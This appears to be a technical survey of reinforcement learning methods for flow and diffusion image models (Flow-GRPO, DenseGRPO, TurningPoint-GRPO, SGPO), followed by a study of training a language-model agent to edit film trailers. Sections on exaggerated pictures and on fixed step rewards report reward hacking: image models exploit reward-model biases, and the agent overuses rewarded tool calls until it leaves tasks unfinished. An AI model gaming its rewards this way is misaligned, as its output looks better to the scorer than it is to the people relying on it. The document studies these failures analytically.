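A pixel with a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4 has a value of 0.2 halfway along the path between them. The true velocity from clean to noise is −1.2, so one step of size 0.5 back toward the clean value gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Real models need more steps because many pictures could have led to the same noisy one, and the model predicts the average of their velocities. A single large step from heavy noise therefore produces a blurred mixture. After a small step, fewer pictures remain possible, so the next prediction is sharper.

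### Denoising steps as actions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. If the steps count down from $T$ to 0, the policy gradient, as *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) writes it, is

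$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

This is REINFORCE with denoising steps in place of tokens. At each step the model computes a proposal $\mu_\theta$ for the next picture, and the sampler adds random noise of size $\sigma_t$, so

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\| x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta \|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

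Suppose the model outputs 0.30 for a pixel and the noise changes it to 0.35. The update moves the model's output towards 0.35 if the finished picture scores above average, and away from 0.35 if it scores below average. One version of DDPO makes a single update from each batch of pictures, and another uses PPO's clipping to make several.

### Why Flow-GRPO adds randomness

A flow model's usual sampler has no noise term $\sigma_t$, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. Different starting noise gives different pictures, but that noise does not come from the model, so training has no action probabilities to raise or lower. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes this as a fundamental conflict between deterministic sampling and the exploration that reinforcement learning needs, and proposes a way to train without a random sampler.

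*Flow-GRPO* (2025) replaces the deterministic sampler with a random one during training:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta - \Delta\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t \sqrt{\Delta}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the picture, and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. The first two terms are the ordinary step. The third removes a little more of the old noise, and the last replaces it with fresh noise.

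These two changes balance. The noise in $x_t$ has amplitude $t$ and variance $t^2$. Reducing the amplitude by $\Delta\sigma_t^2/2t$ lowers the variance by about $\Delta\sigma_t^2$, the same amount that the fresh noise adds. Each picture takes a random path, but the distribution of pictures at each noise level stays the same. The balance is exact only for very small steps, so it is approximate in training, which uses just ten steps.

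The amount of noise affects training. In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the noise coefficient, which Flow-GRPO sets to 0.7. With their own training method, progress became unsteady at 0.4 and clearly worse at 1.0.

Flow-GRPO otherwise follows GRPO, with groups of 24 pictures per prompt. After training, the model returns to its deterministic sampler and takes 40 steps per picture. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that more than 200 papers have followed this work.

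### A delayed reward that is seldom rare

Preference scores for pictures are delayed but never rare. A program that checks whether a picture matches its prompt can fail every picture in a group, but this seldom happens with current models. GenEval checks such things as the number, color and position of objects. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists these scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model:

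| GenEval category | Before training | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colors | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Matching attributes to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

If every prompt were equally hard, a group of 24 pictures would contain no success only 0.1% of the time, even for position, the weakest category. Some prompts are harder than average, so the real share is higher, but most groups still provide a signal from the start. By the end of training, it is more common for every picture in a group to succeed, which happens 79% of the time at a success rate of 0.99.

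Delay is therefore the main difficulty. Flow-GRPO computes one advantage from the finished picture and applies it to every step. Liu and colleagues object that this gives all steps the same weight, even though early steps determine the overall structure and late ones refine details. If a prompt asks for three cats, for example, the early steps might lay out only two and the later steps might give them convincing fur. The low score would then discourage the steps that rendered the fur as much as the steps that left out a cat.

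Copying the score to every step is less harmful here than in text, because the noise this adds grows with the number of steps and there are only ten. However, each step sets tens of thousands of numbers at once, so even a separate score for each step does not identify which part of the picture led to it.

Experiments by Tong and colleagues support the claim that steps differ in importance. Limiting randomness and training to a window of eight steps improved results and saved time, while a window of four made results much worse. Tong and colleagues explain that the last one or two steps barely affect the picture, but that the four-step window also skipped steps that mattered.

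### Rewarding the gain in score

DenseGRPO, a method from Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, gives each step its own reward. It works as follows:

1. The policy generates a picture with the random sampler, and the software saves the noisy picture at every step.
2. From each saved state, the deterministic sampler completes the picture.
3. An ordinary reward model scores each completed picture. Let $R_t$ be the score for the state with $t$ steps left.
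4. The step from $t$ to $t-1$ earns the gain $\Delta R_t = R_{t-1} - R_t$.
5. GRPO compares this gain with those of the other pictures in the group at the same step.

This resembles VinePPO, but the sampler is deterministic, so a single completion gives an exact score for that sampler without averaging several random ones.

Before training, Deng and colleagues also adjust the amount of random noise at each step. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting, nearly every picture's score fell at one of the late steps. The adjustment procedure raises the noise slightly when about as many scores rise as fall, and otherwise lowers it.

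They compared the methods on three tasks with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore is a reward model trained on human choices between pictures:

| Method | GenEval | Accuracy of written text | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 0.59 | 21.72 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.92 | 23.31 |
| DenseGRPO | 0.97 | 0.95 | 24.64 |

The first two tasks had little room for improvement. On PickScore, DenseGRPO scored 2.92 points higher than the untrained model, while Flow-GRPO scored 1.59 points higher. Part of DenseGRPO's lead came from the adjusted noise, but it also beat Flow-GRPO without the adjustment.

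The completions add a lot of computation. Finishing a ten-step picture from every state takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 extra denoising steps, and the reward model must score 11 pictures instead of one. Twenty training steps took 19 GPU hours with full completions, 13 with two-step completions and 11 with one-step completions. Full completions still gave the best results for the same training time.

### Steps that reverse the trend

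A step may matter more than its immediate gain suggests, because everything after it builds on the picture it leaves. TurningPoint-GRPO, the method of Tong and colleagues, starts from the same gains but gives extra credit to turning points. A step is a turning point if it meets three conditions:

- The step before it moved the score against the overall trend, which runs from the score of the starting noise to that of the finished picture.
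- The step itself moves the score with the trend.
- The final score lies in the same direction from the score just before the step.

A turning point receives the whole change in score from just before it to the finished picture, $R_0 - R_t$, instead of its own gain. This reward can be negative if the step turned a rising score into a falling one. The first step has no predecessor, so it receives the whole change whenever it moves the score in the same direction as the overall trend.

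Consider a picture made in four steps, with random noise at each. Completing the starting noise gives a score of 0.50. After the four steps, the scores are 0.40, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.70. If the group's average final score is 0.60, the three methods give this credit, before dividing by the standard deviation or subtracting the average gain:

| Step | Score before and after | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO | TurningPoint-GRPO |
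|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 → 0.45 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 → 0.65 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.65 → 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Flow-GRPO reinforces the first step even though that step lowered the score. DenseGRPO penalizes the step, and its per-step gains add up to +0.20, the total change in score. TurningPoint-GRPO treats the second step as the turning point. Its credits add up to +0.45 because it counts the later gains of 0.20 and 0.05 twice.

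The extra credit, $R_0 - R_t$, is the final score minus a baseline, like PPO's credit with $\lambda = 1$, while the gain from a single step resembles PPO's credit with $\lambda = 0$. TurningPoint-GRPO uses the single-step gain for most steps and the extra credit for a few. However, it picks those few based on how the image turned out, so the usual proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged does not cover it.

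In tests by Tong and colleagues, the method scored 24.73 on PickScore and 0.971 on GenEval, compared with 24.02 and 0.967 for Flow-GRPO. A stricter definition of turning points gave 24.67 and 0.973. Without a KL penalty, the method needed about 700 training steps to match the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached after about 2,300. Each step took longer, but the method was ahead after equal training time. The main comparison includes no version that uses plain score gains, so it does not show how much the turning points contribute. At a given step, only 11–16% of the pictures had a turning point.

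### Can a reward model judge unfinished pictures?

Reward models learn from finished pictures, so their scores for blurred ones are unreliable. Deng and colleagues found that scoring blurred, single-step completions led to worse training than Flow-GRPO, which uses no intermediate scores. Full completions avoid this problem because the reward model scores only clean pictures.

As a check, Deng and colleagues compared the scores of the completions with the final scores, and they took the results as proof of accuracy. The differences were small, and the pictures in a group kept nearly the same ranking from the first step to the last. But if the ranking hardly changes, it depends largely on the starting noise, which the policy does not choose. The gains are then small differences between similar scores, where errors in the reward model matter most. PPO's value networks have the same weakness.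 The check also compares the reward model only with itself, not with human judgments.

A deterministic completion of a half-finished picture does not necessarily represent the average of all random ones. Tong and colleagues argue that it does, because both samplers produce the same distribution of pictures. But the distributions match across all starting points, not from one particular half-finished picture, and the score of one typical picture can differ from the average score of many.

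Dividing by the standard deviation adds another distortion. Both methods do this separately at every step, so a late step that changes scores by a thousandth gets advantages as large as those of an early step that changes them by a tenth. This may partly explain why Tong and colleagues got better results when they left out the last steps.

Some methods don't need a score for each step. Liu and colleagues describe several that generate pictures from a shared beginning and compare the branches, much as TEMPO does with text. Advantage Weighted Matching ignores the generation path altogether. It repeats the flow model's original training on the policy's own finished pictures, weighting each by its advantage. It reportedly trained 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, with similar or better results. A model can therefore learn faster from one delayed score without precise credit for each step.

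### Narrow and exaggerated pictures

Reinforcement learning can make pictures worse while their reward scores rise. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with one common reward model led to oversaturated colors, and training with another led to unnaturally dark pictures. Other models learn to repeat a few compositions or to exaggerate features that the reward model scores highly.

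Loss of variety is an old problem in this field, and *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addressed it for DDPO. Liu and colleagues blame the preferences built into reward models. If a model repeatedly gets higher rewards for one style, its pictures converge on that style. One remedy they describe, DiverseGRPO, groups the pictures for a prompt by meaning and gives a bonus to those in small groups. It increased a measure of variety by 13–18% without reducing quality. The bonus rewards novelty, much like Song and colleagues' penalty for repeated answers.

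Yan, Peng and colleagues argued in *Explore or Converge?* (August 2026) that the way training uses the score is also to blame. In their view, giving every step the same final reward treats very different stages of generation as equal. The model can then find shortcuts that raise the reward without improving the picture, such as repeated structures and exaggerated local patterns.

SGPO divides generation into three stages, which it detects from the amount of noise left and how fast the predicted image's match with the prompt is changing. In the first stage, the policy receives a reward for moving away from the starting noise. In the second, it receives the final score plus a bonus for changes that improve the match with the prompt. In the third, it loses reward for departing from what the original model would have produced.

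Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6, then compared the pictures:

| Method | Aesthetic score | Average difference between pictures | Inception score (quality and variety) | Distance from reference pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.51 | 0.646 | 30.3 | – |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.601 | 26.2 | 95 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 0.548 | 27.9 | 74 |
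| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.653 | 29.8 | 49 |

SGPO kept nearly all the variety that DDPO lost, at almost the same aesthetic score. This is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, because SGPO changes several things at once. Its third stage pulls images back towards the original model, which would preserve variety regardless of how training assigned credit. Its second stage still repeats the final score at every step and adds an exploration bonus. When Yan and colleagues instead used a fixed exploration bonus at all stages, the inception score rose from 21.9 to 22.6, the same gain as with the second stage alone, compared with 23.9 for the full method.

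DenseReward is a more direct test because it divides the final score unevenly among the steps. Yan and colleagues attribute the method to Chan and colleagues, who developed it for text. It did better than DDPO on two of the measures in the table but produced less varied images. Ending the repetition of the same score at every step was therefore not enough to preserve variety.

Mathematically, copying a picture's score to every step is also unlikely to be the main cause. It makes updates noisier, but the policy gradient is still correct on average and the ranking of pictures stays the same. If a dark picture earns the most reward, the reward model must have given it the highest score.

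Deng and colleagues also found slightly more reward hacking in some tasks with DenseGRPO, even though it does not repeat the reward. After training on GenEval, a separate measure of picture quality fell from 4.07 to 3.83 with DenseGRPO and to 4.01 with Flow-GRPO. They suggest that more precise credit also lets the policy fit the reward model's mistakes more closely. TurningPoint-GRPO did not have this problem on GenEval, where its quality scores were higher than Flow-GRPO's.

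Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call illusory advantage. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar pictures, and GRPO magnifies the differences. Four pictures with scores of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as if their scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Tiny biases in the reward model can therefore affect training as strongly as real differences in quality.

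Pref-GRPO uses a second kind of reward model to compare the pictures in pairs, and rewards each picture by its share of wins. This reduced reward hacking and raised the overall score on the paper's own benchmark by 5.84 points. The paper attributes the improvement to the wider spread of the rewards, but GRPO cancels that spread when it divides by the rewards' standard deviation. Four consistently ranked pictures would win 0, 1/3, 2/3 and all of their comparisons, which gives the same four advantages as closer, evenly spaced scores. The benefit more likely comes from better judgments, since picking the better of two similar pictures is easier than giving each an exact score.

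Overall, a biased reward model explains these side effects better than repeating the score does. Repetition may still add to them because it uses updates on late steps that can change only local detail.

### Training an agent to edit film trailers

Video generators use the same denoising methods, but a model can also produce video by editing existing footage with tools. Each action is then a turn in which the model looks at clips, runs a command or writes a file. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026) compares several ways of assigning credit in this kind of editing.

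They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. The tasks follow four stages of an editor's work:

- **Content Selection.** The agent picks the shots that fit a written description from 21 to 36 candidates.
- **Narrative Sequencing.** It puts shuffled shots in order.
- **Rough Cut.** It chooses where each shot begins and ends.
- **Fine Cut.** It adds dialogue, music and transitions to a finished sequence of pictures.

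A program scores the first two by comparing them with the real trailer. For Rough Cut, the program's score counts for 40%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplies the rest. Gemini alone scores Fine Cut, partly against the real trailer and partly without it. All these scores come only after the agent delivers its result.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, for 50 updates with each method. The first method is outcome-only GRPO. The second adds a step reward. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rates each turn three times, and the software compares the average with the ratings of other rollouts at the same turn. The advantage is then

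$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

In one version $\lambda$ stays at 0.5. In another it fades from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30, after which only the outcome counts. Each score is an average over four test runs:

| Method | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
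| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed step rewards | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Fading step rewards | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
| Self-distillation, suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

The 0.46 is calculated from the overall score, which averages all 81 tasks. With fixed step rewards, the agent was worse at Content Selection after training than before. Its score of 0.482 is barely above the 0.478 that an agent would get by selecting every shot.

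### Why fixed step rewards left work unfinished

The agent trained with fixed step rewards made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for the one trained on outcomes. It ran out of budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-trained agent. After update 30, its step rewards kept rising while its outcome scores fell. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent first learned useful habits from the step rewards, such as looking at more footage, then overused them until it had no budget left to deliver a result.

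The formula can lead to this because looking at one more clip is usually sensible in itself, and a judge that rates single turns may not account for the shrinking budget. Suppose two of eight rollouts deliver equally good edits and the other six run out of budget and score 0. Each unfinished rollout has an outcome advantage of −0.54. If one of its turns has a process advantage of +1.5, the formula halves that to +0.75, and the total of +0.21 means training reinforces the turn. If all eight rollouts run out of budget, the outcome advantages are zero and only the step rewards remain. In mathematics, policies padded their solutions with extra steps for similar reasons.

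Fading the step rewards cut unfinished attempts to 6.2%. The agent still viewed more frames per task than the one trained on outcomes (130 versus 84) and wrote longer reasoning.

### Why fading helped most on the longest task

Fading step rewards raised the overall score from 0.413 to 0.447, and almost nine-tenths of that gain came from the Fine Cut task. Fine Cut's score rose by 45% and Narrative Sequencing's by 10%, while scores on the other two tasks fell slightly. Under outcome-only training, Fine Cut took more than 60 turns on average, compared with 30 to 40 for the other tasks.

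Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation based on how good and bad turns mix within one attempt. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash label the untrained model's turns and calculated

$$\text{mixing} = \frac{2 \min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and bad turns. The result is 0 if all the labeled turns are of one kind and 1 if the two kinds are equally common. Fine Cut averaged 0.65 and the other tasks 0.30 to 0.39. A single score for the whole attempt therefore gives more turns the wrong credit in Fine Cut, and separate ratings have more to correct.

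This fits the general rule that uniform credit gets noisier with length, but Fine Cut also had the lowest starting score and is the only task judged entirely by a language model. The outcome judge and the step judge are both from Google's Gemini family. If they favor the same qualities, step rewards would help most on this task even if its length made no difference.

### How self-distillation fared

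The self-distillation runs used on-policy distillation without a reward. The teacher was a frozen copy of the untrained model, given extra information that the student never saw. Its token-by-token feedback was the most detailed in the study, but these runs had the worst results.

A teacher that saw the reference answers left the student's overall score almost unchanged, at 0.277. The 5% of turns on which teacher and student disagreed most contained 47% of the total disagreement but only 18% of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues suspect that averaging over all tokens diluted the influence of these turns.

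The score fell to 0.044 when the teacher saw suggestions from Gemini 3.8 Flash for each turn. The average disagreement and the updates were both about 15 times as large. The student's reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59, and in 35% of attempts it never looked at a picture. A teacher with a good suggestion may have little need to reason or inspect anything, but a student that copies this behavior without the suggestion lacks the information it needs. This would explain the collapse, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the cause was the content of the teacher's feedback or the size of the updates.

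### Limits of the editing study

The study covers one model, one kind of work and 50 training updates. Each stage has only 14 to 26 test tasks, all from the same six films. The four test runs reduce chance variation in the evaluation but not in the training. Each task starts from correct earlier work, so the results do not show how well an agent would edit a whole trailer, where its early mistakes would carry over.

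Zhao and colleagues chose the fading period after seeing when fixed step rewards began to do harm, and another task might need a different period. The ratings also require many calls to the judge, 180 for an attempt of 60 turns, although the calls can stop once the weight reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues did not test methods that estimate the value of each turn from outcomes instead of asking a judge, so the harm from fixed step rewards may not occur with those methods.
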